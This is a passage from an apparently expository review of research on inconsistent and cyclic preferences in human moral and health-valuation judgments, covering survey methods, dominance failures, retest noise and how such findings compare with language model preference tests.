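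For each of the remaining 79 people, the experimenters counted the option chosen at least two out of three times as that person's preference. The share who preferred the larger, healthier group was 58% for groups 1 and 2, 54% for groups 2 and 3, and 52% for groups 3 and 4. It fell to 38% for groups 4 and 5, which are also similar in size. It was between 24% and 42% for pairs two steps apart, and 23% for groups 1 and 5.

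Forty-seven people (59.5%) had no cycles among the five groups. Twenty-eight (35.4%) had cycles of the kind the heuristic predicts, such as preferring group 1 to group 2, group 2 to group 3, and group 3 to group 1. The other four (5.1%) had cycles the heuristic does not explain. If people had answered at random, 88% would have had at least one cycle.

Each person faced ten triads, and the 32 people with cycles could each have had one to five cyclic triads, so between 4% and 20% of all triads were cyclic. Taking the majority of three answers to each question removes some noise, so asking each question only once might have produced more cycles.

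Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that random errors would produce cycles in both directions equally often, so the split of 28 to four is very unlikely to be chance. But ties between neighbouring groups, as in a semiorder, could produce a similar imbalance. The participants' explanations make this less likely. When asked afterwards about groups 1 and 2, 41% mentioned the small difference in health gain. One participant wrote that choosing group 1 helped 21 more people and that the severity differed by only 0.04. Another 30% said they wanted to help those who were worse off.

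The experimenters also looked for the rule that best matched each person's choices. The similarity heuristic was the best match for 42% of people, always helping the worst off for 35%, always helping the greater number for 13%, and maximizing total well-being for 5%, with the remaining 5% tied between two rules. For the 42% figure, the experimenters let people differ in how far apart two groups must be to seem dissimilar. When they instead assumed that everyone saw only neighbouring groups as similar, the figure fell to 37%. The heuristic correctly predicted 78.5% of the choices of the people matched to it.

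Arithmetic mistakes by participants trying to maximize total well-being are probably not the explanation, even though the totals for neighbouring groups are so close. In another choice, participants could treat 50 patients with well-being of 0.80 or ten with 0.05. The totals are easy to work out, and treating the 50 does slightly more good (10.0 against 9.5), yet 86% preferred to treat the ten. Nearly half of all participants (49%) preferred group 1 to group 2 but chose the ten here, so they accepted a lower total both times, first to help the better off and then to help the worse off.

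The majority's preferences were cyclic too. Most people preferred group 1 to group 2, group 2 to group 3, and group 3 to group 4, but most preferred group 3 to group 1, and group 4 to both group 1 and group 2. Two of the ten triads are therefore cyclic, and groups 1 to 4 together form a longer cycle.

The size of these effects probably depends on how the choices were displayed. The screen showed the number of patients in much larger type than the well-being figures, and gave well-being before and after treatment without stating the gain. Both features could have made neighbouring groups look more alike in health. Voorhoeve and colleagues reply that participants gave health plenty of weight in the other choices, which used the same display. That rules out the possibility that participants neglected health in general, but stating the gain clearly might still have reduced the number of cycles.

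They conclude that moral judgments are untrustworthy when they come from the similarity heuristic, and suggest that this applies to the examples of Rachels and Temkin as well. That suggestion is less well supported than the experimental result. Between groups 2 and 1, the harm becomes 44% milder and the number of patients rises by only 78%, so the total harm falls slightly and the step is wrong under every standard theory of justice. In the sequence from A to Z, the total rises by 70% at each step. A person who accepts those steps may be adding up the suffering correctly, and if she makes a mistake, it may be in her judgment about A and Z.

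## Health-state valuation and life-saving surveys

Health economists have asked far more people to compare illnesses and lives than moral psychologists have. Health services must decide which treatments to fund, and many measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Researchers survey the public to set those fractions and to find out whether people think the same health gain matters more for some patients than for others. The table gives a typical question for each of three survey methods.

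| Method | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Time trade-off | Would you rather live ten years in a wheelchair or six years in full health? |
| Person trade-off | How many 40-year-olds would we have to treat for it to be as good as treating 100 ten-year-olds? |
| Discrete choice experiment | Would you choose 15 more years with a migraine once a week, or 20 more years without migraines but with a 33% risk of dying at once? |

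In a time trade-off, the interviewer changes the number of healthy years until the respondent finds them as good as, say, ten years in a wheelchair. If that happens at six years, life in a wheelchair has a value of 6/10, or 0.6. For a state the respondent considers worse than death, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If she finds those 20 years only as good as four healthy years, the value is 4/10 − 1 = −0.6. A person trade-off is similar, but the interviewer changes the size of one group of patients. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents make simple choices between options, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much weight people give to each attribute.

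The methods differ in the inconsistencies they can reveal. Time trade-off answers never form a cycle, because each state gets a single number, but a respondent can give a higher number to a plainly worse state. This is a dominance failure, like choosing an option that is worse in at least one respect and better in none. Discrete choices can contain dominance failures too, as well as cycles if the experimenter asks about all three pairs in a triad. Person trade-offs produce ratios, and three ratios may be inconsistent with each other even when there is no cycle.

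### Dominance failures

Many time trade-off surveys describe health with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that grades problems from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Researchers write each state as five digits, one per dimension. State 11121 is slight pain with no other problems, while 22321 is worse on three dimensions and the same on the other two. A respondent who values 22321 above 11121 commits a dominance failure.

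Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, studied 1,296 people in five Chinese cities, who each valued ten health states. Forty-four per cent valued a logically worse state above a better one at least once. Everyone had at least nine chances to do so, because every set of ten included the worst state, 55555. The published averages imply that people misordered only about 3% of the pairs in which one state was logically worse.

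*One-to-one versus group setting for conducting computer-assisted TTO studies* reports pilot surveys in England and the Netherlands in which respondents misordered 9.4% of such pairs, but fewer than 4% of respondents made these errors. Some of them misordered several pairs, and some other respondents valued no such pairs.

People seldom choose a dominated option when they see both options together. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 experiments published in 2015, of which 28 included a dominance test. Researchers from 14 of these supplied further data. The share of participants who chose the supposedly dominated option ranged from 0% to 21%, but it exceeded 10% in only one study, where neither option was dominant. The 4.5% in the life-saving experiment with 82 people is within the usual range. Time trade-off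 respondents value one state at a time, so they can more easily misorder two states without noticing.

Tervonen and colleagues also calculated how many failures to expect from random error. In the usual model, if the better option is ahead by v, the probability of choosing the worse one is

1 / (1 + eᵛ)

The model predicts a dominance failure rate of 4.7% when the better option has a lead of 3, and 27% when it has a lead of 1. The leads were estimated from the weights people gave to the attributes in the experiment. The observed failure rate was significantly below the prediction in seven of the 14 choice sets, above it in two, and not significantly different in the other five. Ordinary noise can therefore explain most failures. People also seem to notice an obviously inferior option more reliably than the model assumes, so a low dominance failure rate does not show that they answer harder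 questions consistently.

### Cycles in choices about health

Few health surveys are designed to detect cycles. In *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019) gave researchers a program that checks data for six kinds of problem. Of the 67 researchers they contacted, 21 sent back results, covering 55 datasets. Only three datasets included a test of transitivity. None of the three showed a failure, but three datasets from researchers who volunteered their results cannot establish that cycles are rare. Failures were most frequent in tests of stability, which usually repeat a question to see whether the answer changes.

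Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, ran a direct test with 98 economics students in Kiel. They used two triads of options, of which this was the first:

| Option | Chance of immediate death | Further years of life if you survive | Days with migraine each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

Someone who always picks the option that is better on more attributes will choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. In the first triad, only one student gave this cycle and five gave the reverse. In the second, two gave the predicted cycle and six gave the reverse. In total, 6.1% of students gave a cycle in the first triad and 8.2% in the second, far below the 25% expected from random answers. The students could not easily check their answers for consistency, because the questions were split between two booklets,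 one answered at the start of class and the other at the end, and neither contained a whole triad.

After a pretest, Schmidt and Stolpe adjusted the options so that errors would produce both cycles about equally often. They found no significant imbalance in either triad and concluded there was no sign of systematic intransitivity. Across both triads, the cycles split 11 to 3. If the cycles were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so a weak tendency towards one cycle remains possible. But random errors alone could explain the overall rate of cycles, since a student with a fixed ranking who made an error on 8% of answers would give a cycle in about 7% of triads.

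### Person trade-offs that do not multiply

Suppose a respondent says that curing one person of illness A is as good as curing ten people of illness B, and that curing one person of B is as good as curing ten of illness C. If the ratios multiply, curing one person of A should be as good as curing 10 × 10 = 100 people of C. If she says 50, her ratios don't multiply.

Researchers often call this a failure of transitivity, but her answers do not form a cycle and may be perfectly transitive. She regards one A as equal to ten B and to 50 C, so transitivity requires ten B to equal 50 C. Her other answer was only that one B equals ten C. To get from there to ten B equalling 100 C, we must assume that making both groups ten times larger does not affect the comparison, and she may disagree. For example, she could score the possible cures like this:

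| Illness | One person cured | Ten people cured | 50 people cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | | |
| B | 3 | 9 | |
| C | 1 | 3 | 9 |

All three of her answers follow from these scores, and curing more people of the same illness is always better. She would contradict herself only if she also said that curing ten people of B is as good as curing 100 of C. Then curing 50 people of C and curing 100 would both be as good as curing one person of A, so they would have to be equally good.

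Ratios that do not multiply are still a problem for the surveys. In *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, for instance, respondents compare each health programme with a common alternative. The researchers use those answers to infer the programmes' relative values, which is unreliable if the ratios do not multiply.

Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, studied how members of the public prioritise patients of different ages. In very few responses did the ratios multiply, meaning that the ratio between the first and third age groups equalled the first-to-second ratio times the second-to-third. They also checked ordinal transitivity, which depends only on which age group a person favours, not on the size of the ratios. After they excluded people who failed this check, their results suggested that the ratios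 did multiply on average. This is a much weaker result than each person's ratios multiplying, since individual deviations in opposite directions can cancel out.

Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, asked 44 master's students to compare four chronic health states and one fatal one in all ten possible pairs. They analysed the 39 who were willing to trade and whose answers ranked the states consistently. None met even a minimum standard for multiplicative transitivity, which requires the trade-off ratio between states A and C to equal the ratio between A and B times the ratio between B and C. The students did no better when the states were similar in severity, or when the comparison did not involve preventing death. Twenty-two of them also answered a version with a reference group of 100 people instead of 10, and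 did no better.

A much larger survey found higher pass rates with a more lenient test. Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026), in *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains to Adults?*, surveyed 2,098 Australians aged 16 and over. In one set of questions, respondents chose whether to give two extra years of life to 100 patients of one age or 100 of another. After each choice, the survey changed the size of the preferred group to find the size at which the respondent considered the two groups equally important. A respondent might compare ages 4 and 14, then 14 and 40, then 4 and 40. She passed if her answer for 4 and 40 was within 20 patients of the number implied by her other two answers and did not reverse the implied preference.

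When respondents could say they had no preference, 55% passed, compared with 43.4% when they had to choose. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since forced choices between groups that seem equally important can produce cycles.

Anyone who says that age makes no difference in all three comparisons automatically passes this test. In the group allowed to express no preference, about 27% of answers about two extra years of life gave neither age priority. If these came from 27% of people who never gave priority to any age, only 38% of the others passed. Someone who would always treat one younger patient rather than 100 older ones also passes, because the predicted and actual group sizes are both close to zero.

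Others failed despite having a reasonable view. For example, a respondent might regard 50 younger patients as equal to 100 older ones in every comparison. Her first two answers imply that 25 four-year-olds equal 100 people aged 40, but when asked directly she answers 50, so she fails by 25 patients. Peasgood and colleagues point out that she may be willing to favour younger patients only up to a limit, so they did not treat failure as a sign of carelessness or exclude anyone for it.

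*When are person tradeoffs valid?* (Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt, 2009) shows that the ratios measure relative value if people don't care which individuals benefit and are indifferent between policies that offer every patient the same chances. The value of a policy is then the sum of the values of the individual improvements, so doubling the number of patients who get the same improvement doubles the value. The ratios also multiply, so the ratio between improvements A and C equals the ratio between A and B times the ratio between B and C.

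They tested the second condition on 113 students. One question described two equally large groups of patients in poor health. The first policy gave a 50% chance that everyone would recover and a 50% chance that nobody would. Under the second, exactly one group would recover, with each group equally likely to be the one. Every patient had a 50% chance of recovery under both policies, but only about 40% of the students were indifferent between them. About 25% were indifferent both here and in a second test. People who care about how benefits are distributed can therefore have good reasons for giving ratios that do not multiply.

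### Why people fail these tests

Inattention explains some of these failures, but not all. Of the 2,333 people who completed the Australian survey online, 231 (10%) failed an attention check. In a discrete choice experiment with 201 respondents, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, asked the 34 who failed a validity test about their choices. Between 38% and 42% gave explanations other than ignoring some of the information or using a shortcut. The researchers recommend treating such answers as unexpected responses that need further inquiry.

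People also misunderstand the task, sometimes because of the interviewer. In the Chinese survey, the relative risk of severe inconsistency was about seven times as high for one interviewer's respondents as for a typical interviewer's. Inconsistency became less common as interviewers gained experience, and slight inconsistency was less common when they spent longer on the practice example about life in a wheelchair. Human inconsistency rates therefore partly reflect how well interviewers explained the questions.

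Other respondents understand the question but reject its assumptions. The Australian survey specified identical health gains for children and adults, yet when asked about the reasons for their choices, 65% of respondents agreed that illness would have consequences for children's future health. Interviews in *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value of health gains* likewise found that people's priorities depended largely on how they imagined the illness or the extra years would affect each age group. Tervonen and colleagues give the example of a participant who assumes that more expensive care must be better, and so may choose an option that looks dominated but that she believes is better.

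People accept some of their inconsistencies as mistakes. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, 100 respondents saw the ranking implied by their time trade-off answers and could remove any value they thought was wrong. Forty respondents removed a total of 67 of the 1,000 values, most often the value for 55555. That state is worse than every other, so one misplaced value for it can create up to nine dominance failures.

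Refusing to trade lives is different, because it may be a considered moral view. In the Australian person trade-offs, between 24% and 28% of answers gave neither age group priority when the survey allowed this. One respondent wrote, "I cannot be the one to decide who should be given extra life". Other respondents still preferred their favoured group when it had one patient and the other had 100. When the survey asked in general terms about care that extends life, 55% said that priority should be the same regardless of age, about twice the share who took that position in the trade-offs. Peasgood and colleagues suggest that the numerical questions may push people to make trade-offs even when they start with no clear preference.

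Refusing to trade can make someone look perfectly consistent. In *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, a time trade-off study of about 50 patients, two would not give up any years of life to avoid any of the health states, and nine gave up the same number of years for every state. These 11 people never valued a worse state above a better one, but their answers don't show how consistently they would have ranked the states if they had distinguished between them.

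### What happens when researchers exclude people

In 46% of the experiments with a dominance test that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed, researchers used the test, alone or with others, to exclude participants. Excluding careless respondents may make the data more precise. In the cystic fibrosis study, 33% of patients gave inconsistent answers, and the effects of adding physiotherapy or an inhaled medicine on the average values were statistically significant only when the researchers excluded these patients.

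But exclusion also makes the sample less representative, and Tervonen and colleagues warn that it may disproportionately remove people with poor numeracy or little knowledge of health. Ten of the studies they reviewed checked whether exclusion affected the estimated preferences, and none found an effect. Exclusion could still change the failure rate, because a small group can account for many of the failures.

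In the Chinese survey, the 74 severely inconsistent people were under 6% of the sample but accounted for roughly a third of the misordered pairs. Leaving them out would lower the average share of misordered pairs from 3.2% to 2.3%. The share of people with at least one failure would fall proportionally much less, from 44% to 41%.

Exclusion affects cycle rates in the same way. If 90% of respondents have a fixed ranking and make errors on 5% of answers, while the other 10% answer at random, the combined cycle rate is 6.8%. Excluding everyone who fails one very easy dominance question would lower the rate to 5.8%, because about half of the random respondents would pass by luck. Excluding all the random respondents would lower it to 4.8%.

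Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested such screening questions in four new surveys and found them unreliable. They recommend a statistical measure of how well a model predicts each respondent's choices. This may identify careless people better, but it would be a poor way to select a sample for measuring cycles. The usual models give each option a single value, so they will fit someone with cyclic preferences badly, and researchers may exclude the people whose cycles they want to count.

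Some respondents drop out or are excluded before the analysis. In the Australian survey, 1,565 of the 3,898 people who started dropped out, mostly during the introductory video. Of those who finished online, 313 (13.4%) failed at least one quality check, though the researchers reinstated 37 of them. In EQ-5D surveys, project teams now train interviewers until their data reach set quality standards. According to *Comparing heuristic valuation processes between health state valuation from child and adult perspectives*, researchers typically no longer report data quality because of this training. Published failure rates therefore tend to describe people who stayed to the end, received careful instructions and passed several checks, and are probably lower than the rates among unselected members of the public.

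### One's own health and other people's lives

Time trade-offs, and choices like those of the students in Kiel, concern the respondent's own health. Many of the errors people make in them should also occur in moral questions, because people can misread a description, overlook a detail or get tired in a long survey whoever the patient is. But the errors could be more or less frequent in moral questions, since those may be harder or people may pay more attention to them.

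Fairness matters only when more than one person is involved. Doctor and colleagues asked students to choose between two policies for two patients, one in fair health and one in poor health. The first policy would improve the health of both, from fair to good and from poor to fair. The second would leave the first patient in fair health and take the other from poor to good. Both policies would leave one patient in good health and the other in fair health, but a majority preferred the policy that helped both. When a single person goes from poor to fair health and then from fair to good, nobody is left out.

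The cycle rates for the two kinds of choice are also hard to compare. About 7% of triads were cyclic in Kiel, and between 4% and 20% were cyclic in the life-saving experiment with 82 people. The experimenters designed the two sets of choices around different rules, and hardly anyone in Kiel followed the expected one. The life-saving rates are based on majority answers, whereas the students in Kiel answered each question once. These differences could easily outweigh any effect of choosing for other people.

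## Answer noise, fatigue and repeat reliability

People make mistakes and waver over close choices, so they sometimes give cyclic answers even when they have a settled ranking. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking some questions twice, because the errors that produce these cycles also make people contradict their earlier answers.

### Cycles from noise alone

Suppose a respondent ranks x above y and y above z, but gives the opposite answer on each pair with probability e, and her errors are independent. If her only error is on x and y, or on y and z, she has just swapped two neighbours and her answers still fit a ranking. They form a cycle in two cases:

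- She errs on x and z but on neither of the other pairs, with probability e(1 − e)².
- She errs on both of the other pairs but not on x and z, with probability e²(1 − e).

The total is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If a respondent has one transitive ranking and each answer independently has probability e of being an error, her answers to the three pairwise questions about three options form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). This is the noise-only cycle rate. Retest disagreement is the share of identical questions that the same respondent answers differently when asked again. Her two answers to a question differ when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). The noise-only cycle rate is therefore half the retest disagreement.

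| Error rate e | Retest disagreement | Noise-only cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 16% |
| 0.5 (guessing) | 50% | 25% |

Every triad has the same chance of being cyclic, however long the list. A respondent with an error rate of 0.05 who compares seven items makes about one error in her 21 answers, and on average 1.7 of her 35 triads are cyclic.

The rule also works for a group whose members have different error rates. Each member's expected cycle rate is half their disagreement rate, so the group's average cycle rate is half its average disagreement rate. Calculating the cycle rate from the average error rate instead would overestimate it. If half the group never errs and the other half errs on 20% of answers, the average error rate is 10%, which would give a cycle rate of 9%, but the true rate is 8%.

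Noise produces more cycles in one direction than the other. At an error rate of 0.1, nine in ten of a respondent's cycles run the same way, because they take only one error, on x and z, while the opposite cycle takes errors on both other pairs. If most people share a ranking, more of the group's cycles will therefore run in one direction too. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) points out that researchers have often mistaken this kind of imbalance for evidence of cyclic preferences.

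In the lottery experiment by Butler and Pogrebna, the students changed 32% of their answers when they saw the same pairs again. By the rule, noise should have made about 16% of passes through a triad cyclic, but 26.5% were cyclic for the ten designed triads. Either some of the students had cyclic preferences, or their errors were concentrated on particular pairs.

### When some pairs are harder than others

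The half-of-retest rule assumes that all three pairs are equally difficult. If the error rates are a for x and y, b for y and z, and c for x and z, the noise-only cycle rate is

(1 − a)(1 − b)c + ab(1 − c)

Usually x and z are the easiest to distinguish because they are furthest apart in the ranking. With error rates of 0.3 on the two close pairs and 0.1 on the distant pair, the cycle rate is 4.9% + 8.1% = 13%. Retest disagreement is 42% on each close pair and 18% on the distant one, an average of 34%, so the half-of-retest rule gives 17%. This estimate is too high because most errors fall on the close pairs, where a single error cannot create a cycle.

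The rule can also give too low a figure. Birnbaum describes someone with a single ranking who errs 10% of the time on each of the two close pairs and 30% of the time on the distant one. Half her average retest disagreement is 13%, but 25% of her passes are cyclic, the same rate as random guessing would produce. Her choice probabilities also violate the triangle inequality, even though her ranking never changes.

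Moral questions could have this structure if neighbouring options differ in one obvious respect and the outer two differ in several. In a spectrum sequence, for example, people may find each step easy to judge but hesitate when comparing the two ends, such as one person's agony and millions of hangnails. It is therefore safer to measure retest disagreement separately for each pair and use the full formula.

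### Retests of moral judgments

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all from the UK, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several others. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants rated whether the visitor should do it, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 meaning "neither". They rated the same dilemmas again 6–8 days later, and 241 did so a third time after another 6–8 days.

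Between the first two sessions, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched from approving the act to rejecting it or the reverse. The share was 20% for the gas leak and 8% for a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for organs. The average reversal was 3.6 points, so these were not just small movements around the midpoint, and 54% of people reversed on at least one dilemma. Between the second and third sessions, 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint.

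People would probably have reversed more of their answers if they had been forced to choose a side. Between the first two sessions, another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. If people at the midpoint had instead picked a side at random, about half of these changes would have been reversals, bringing the total to nearly 20% of ratings. People who chose the midpoint both times would have added more reversals.

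In an earlier report on the same project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that people's judgments about the dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to two moral questionnaires. Rehren had expected the judgments to be unusually unstable, since dilemmas like these are designed to be hard.

The pairwise choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) are closer to the questions in a test of transitivity. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 52 people answered 60 questions per session, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session. The experimenters shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

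People departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three questions where almost everyone agreed, and 12–14% of the time on three controversial questions. Boerstler and colleagues call this "instability" and put it at roughly 10–18% for controversial questions across both studies. This estimates the error rate e, not retest disagreement. Allowing for the large differences between people, the results for the three controversial questions imply a retest disagreement of about 20%.

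*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the question. It was lowest when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features, and higher when the advantages were evenly divided between the patients.

| Questions | Retest disagreement | Half of that |
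|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, first interval | 14% | 7% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, second interval | 12% | 6% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, uncontroversial choices | about 1% | under 1% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, controversial choices | about 20% | about 10% |
| Keswani and colleagues, six choices | roughly 11–32% | roughly 6–16% |

The last row is the least certain, because it treats everyone as equally unstable. Measuring how often people depart from their usual answer also understates the error rate when there are few repeats, because which answer counts as usual depends partly on chance. Someone who answered a question six times by flipping a coin would appear to have an instability of 34% on average, instead of 50%.

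None of these studies measured a cycle rate, so the last column shows the rate that noise alone would produce if all three pairs in a triad were as unstable as the questions in that row. Real triads usually mix hard and easy pairs. If the error rate were 13% for the two close pairs, as for the controversial kidney questions, and 1% for the distant pair, noise would make 2.4% of passes cyclic, whereas the half-of-retest rule would give 7.9%.

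Accidental clicks explain little of the instability. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice and could go back and change it, but they changed it on fewer than 2% of presentations of any repeated question. On the controversial questions, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests they weren't rushing. The better explanation is that some decisions were close, since people were more likely to waver between two patients when a statistical model of their own choices gave both patients similar priority.

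### Changes of mind between sessions

A person who answers the same question differently a week later may have changed her mind. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) distinguish such changes from random errors, which include misreading a question, forgetting part of it or pressing the wrong button. As in Birnbaum's other true-and-error models, they attribute contradictory answers entirely to error only when both answers come from the same short session.

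Let d be the retest disagreement within a session, and let q be the probability that her true preference on a question has reversed by the next session. Disagreement between the sessions is then

d + q(1 − 2d)

With an error rate of 5%, the disagreement rate between repeated answers, d, is 9.5%. If 10% of a respondent's preferences have reversed by the next session, disagreement rises to 17.6%. Halving that to estimate the share of triads that noise makes cyclic gives 8.8%, nearly double the 4.75% that noise would make cyclic within either session. Retests days apart therefore tend to exaggerate the noise in a single sitting.

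The kidney figures come mostly from comparing answers given in different sessions. Someone who completed all ten sessions of the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues answered each repeated question 20 times. These answers form 190 pairs, only ten of which come from the same session.

Birnbaum found clear signs of changing preferences in choices between gambles. Each of 22 people answered every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Of these, 21 reversed their answers more often between sessions that were further apart, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences had changed. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, even after the analysis separated error from change.

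The evidence of drift in moral choices is weaker. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well that person's models agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which steady noise would not cause, but the correlation was small (−0.12). Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible questions, compared with 88% for simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule. They took the gap as evidence that people had changed how they decided, but ordinary noise could explain at least part of it, because the simulated respondents made no errors.

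A third session helps separate errors from lasting changes. Of the people who reversed between the first two sessions, half would reverse again in the third if every reversal were due to independent error, and none would if they had changed their minds for good and made no errors. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that most of the changes did not last, and that people who had reversed on a dilemma had about five times the odds of reversing on it again, compared with people who had not.

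Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. This fits noise better than reflection, though moods or circumstances could also have shifted judgments back and forth from week to week.

### Fatigue and learning

People's answers can change over the course of a long survey. The kidney studies used the same format as a discrete choice experiment, with 60 questions per session, which took about 22 minutes in the study by Keswani and colleagues. A tired participant might read less carefully and make more errors. If her error rate rose from 5% to 15%, her noise-only cycle rate would rise from 4.75% to 12.75%. If she always clicked on the left-hand patient, with the sides assigned at random, her cycle rate would reach 25%.

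Fatigue can also make answers look more consistent. Someone who stops weighing eight features and always favours the patient with more years to gain can give a strict cycle only when patients tie on that feature. Keswani and colleagues divided participants into four groups by how stable their answers were and how stable the models fitted to those answers were. In the two groups with more stable answers, 196 people in all, participants tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions.

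Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered most to them. Both explanations fit the same choices, so the choices cannot show which is right. The direct evidence on fatigue is mixed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies suggesting that tiredness affects moral judgment and two that cast doubt on it.

The study's own results weakly suggest learning, since the correlation between ratings in successive sessions rose from 0.66 to 0.74 and reversals fell from 14% to 12%. But these changes are small, and 47 people had left the sample or failed an attention check by the third session, so the remaining participants may have been more careful to begin with.

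Feedback can change people's moral preferences more directly. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants learned new moral rules by having their decisions corrected. Their preferences then shifted towards the rules when applying them led to utilitarian choices. Most surveys do not give such feedback, but earlier questions may still influence later ones.

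In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) gave 179 people a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can kill one person to save others, and raised or lowered the number of lives saved from one question to the next. Most people gave the same answer throughout. The other 24.6% either switched at some threshold or gave answers that depended on the order of the questions. Only the order effect suggests inconsistency, because a person can reasonably refuse to kill one person to save five but agree to do it to save 500.

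The timing of repeated questions matters because the error rate may change during a session. If all the repeats come at the end, when people are tired, the noise estimate will be too high for the earlier questions. Repeating some questions early and others late would reveal a change. But a few repeats are not enough to measure one person's noise. Someone with an error rate of 10% has a 30% chance of answering all six repeated questions the same way both times.

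### Shifts caused by the method or context

People can also change their answers in a predictable direction when the experimenter changes the task. Landy and colleagues compared killing someone directly to save many people with killing someone indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as morally worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together, perhaps because the numbers saved were easier to compare side by side.

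Judgments also varied with the type of answer requested. Participants judged the direct killing to be the better act more often in a matching task than when they chose between the acts or rated them. In a matching task, people supply the value that would make two options equally good, much as in a person trade-off. People who trusted their intuition more were more susceptible to these reversals.

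Hao and Lewis produced shifts by adding an option that hardly anyone should want. In one question, 51 students chose a rescue plan after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33. The third plan was worse than one of these two:

| Version | Third plan | Clearly worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% chance of saving 22 people | A |
| 2 | 25% chance of saving 33 people | B |

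Adding a third plan that was clearly worse than A made people more likely to choose A, and adding one clearly worse than B made them more likely to choose B. Individual students switched in this way on about 10–15% of pairs of questions. When the third plan was worse on only one attribute, as it is here, 84% of the switches between A and B went the predicted way, whereas random wavering would send about half each way. When the third plan was worse than both A and B, 33% went the predicted way.

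The noise formula does not cover such shifts, because it assumes independent errors around one fixed ranking. Suppose the wording of one question in a triad draws attention to the number of lives saved, while the other two emphasise the chance of success. A respondent might then give the same cyclic answers every time. Her retest disagreement would be zero, so the formula would wrongly predict no cycles.

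The formula can also fail in the other direction. Someone who reverses her whole ranking when the emphasis changes between sessions would have a retest disagreement of 100% but never give a cycle.

### Retesting a language model

A language model does not get tired. If each question goes into a separate prompt, its earlier answers cannot influence the later ones. At temperature zero, its retest disagreement on identical prompts should be zero, so the kind of noise the formula describes cannot explain any cycles it produces. At higher temperatures, the formula applies if the model's most probable answers fit a ranking and each draw is independent.

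Researchers often wait two weeks before retesting people, but waiting serves no purpose with an unchanged model. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) instead had the same model complete a personality questionnaire several times under the same conditions, to control for the effects of the prompt and of randomness in the output. This measures how much a model's answers to identical questions vary.

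The human retests of moral judgment often changed how the questions were presented. Participants in the kidney studies usually saw the patients or their features in a new arrangement, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two sessions. Human retest disagreement therefore includes some effects of presentation, while repeating an identical prompt to a model excludes them. A comparable retest of a model would need similar changes to the questions, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could then change its answers often.

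## One respondent or the majority as the human comparison

Researchers could compare a language model's cycle rate with that of one person, a typical person or a crowd's majority, and these rates can differ even when they come from the same human answers. In the life-saving experiment by Voorhoeve and colleagues, 59.5% of people had no cycles, so the median person's cycle rate was zero. The average rate across all participants was between 4% and 20%. The majority's preferences were cyclic on two of the ten triads, or 20%. A model that gave cyclic answers on just one of the ten triads would have a higher cycle rate than the median person but a lower one than the majority.

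### How a majority can create or hide cycles

Voting can turn transitive preferences into a cycle. Ramon Llull noticed this in the thirteenth century when writing about church elections, and Condorcet set it out formally in 1785, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) recount in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The standard example needs only three people, who here rank three harms:

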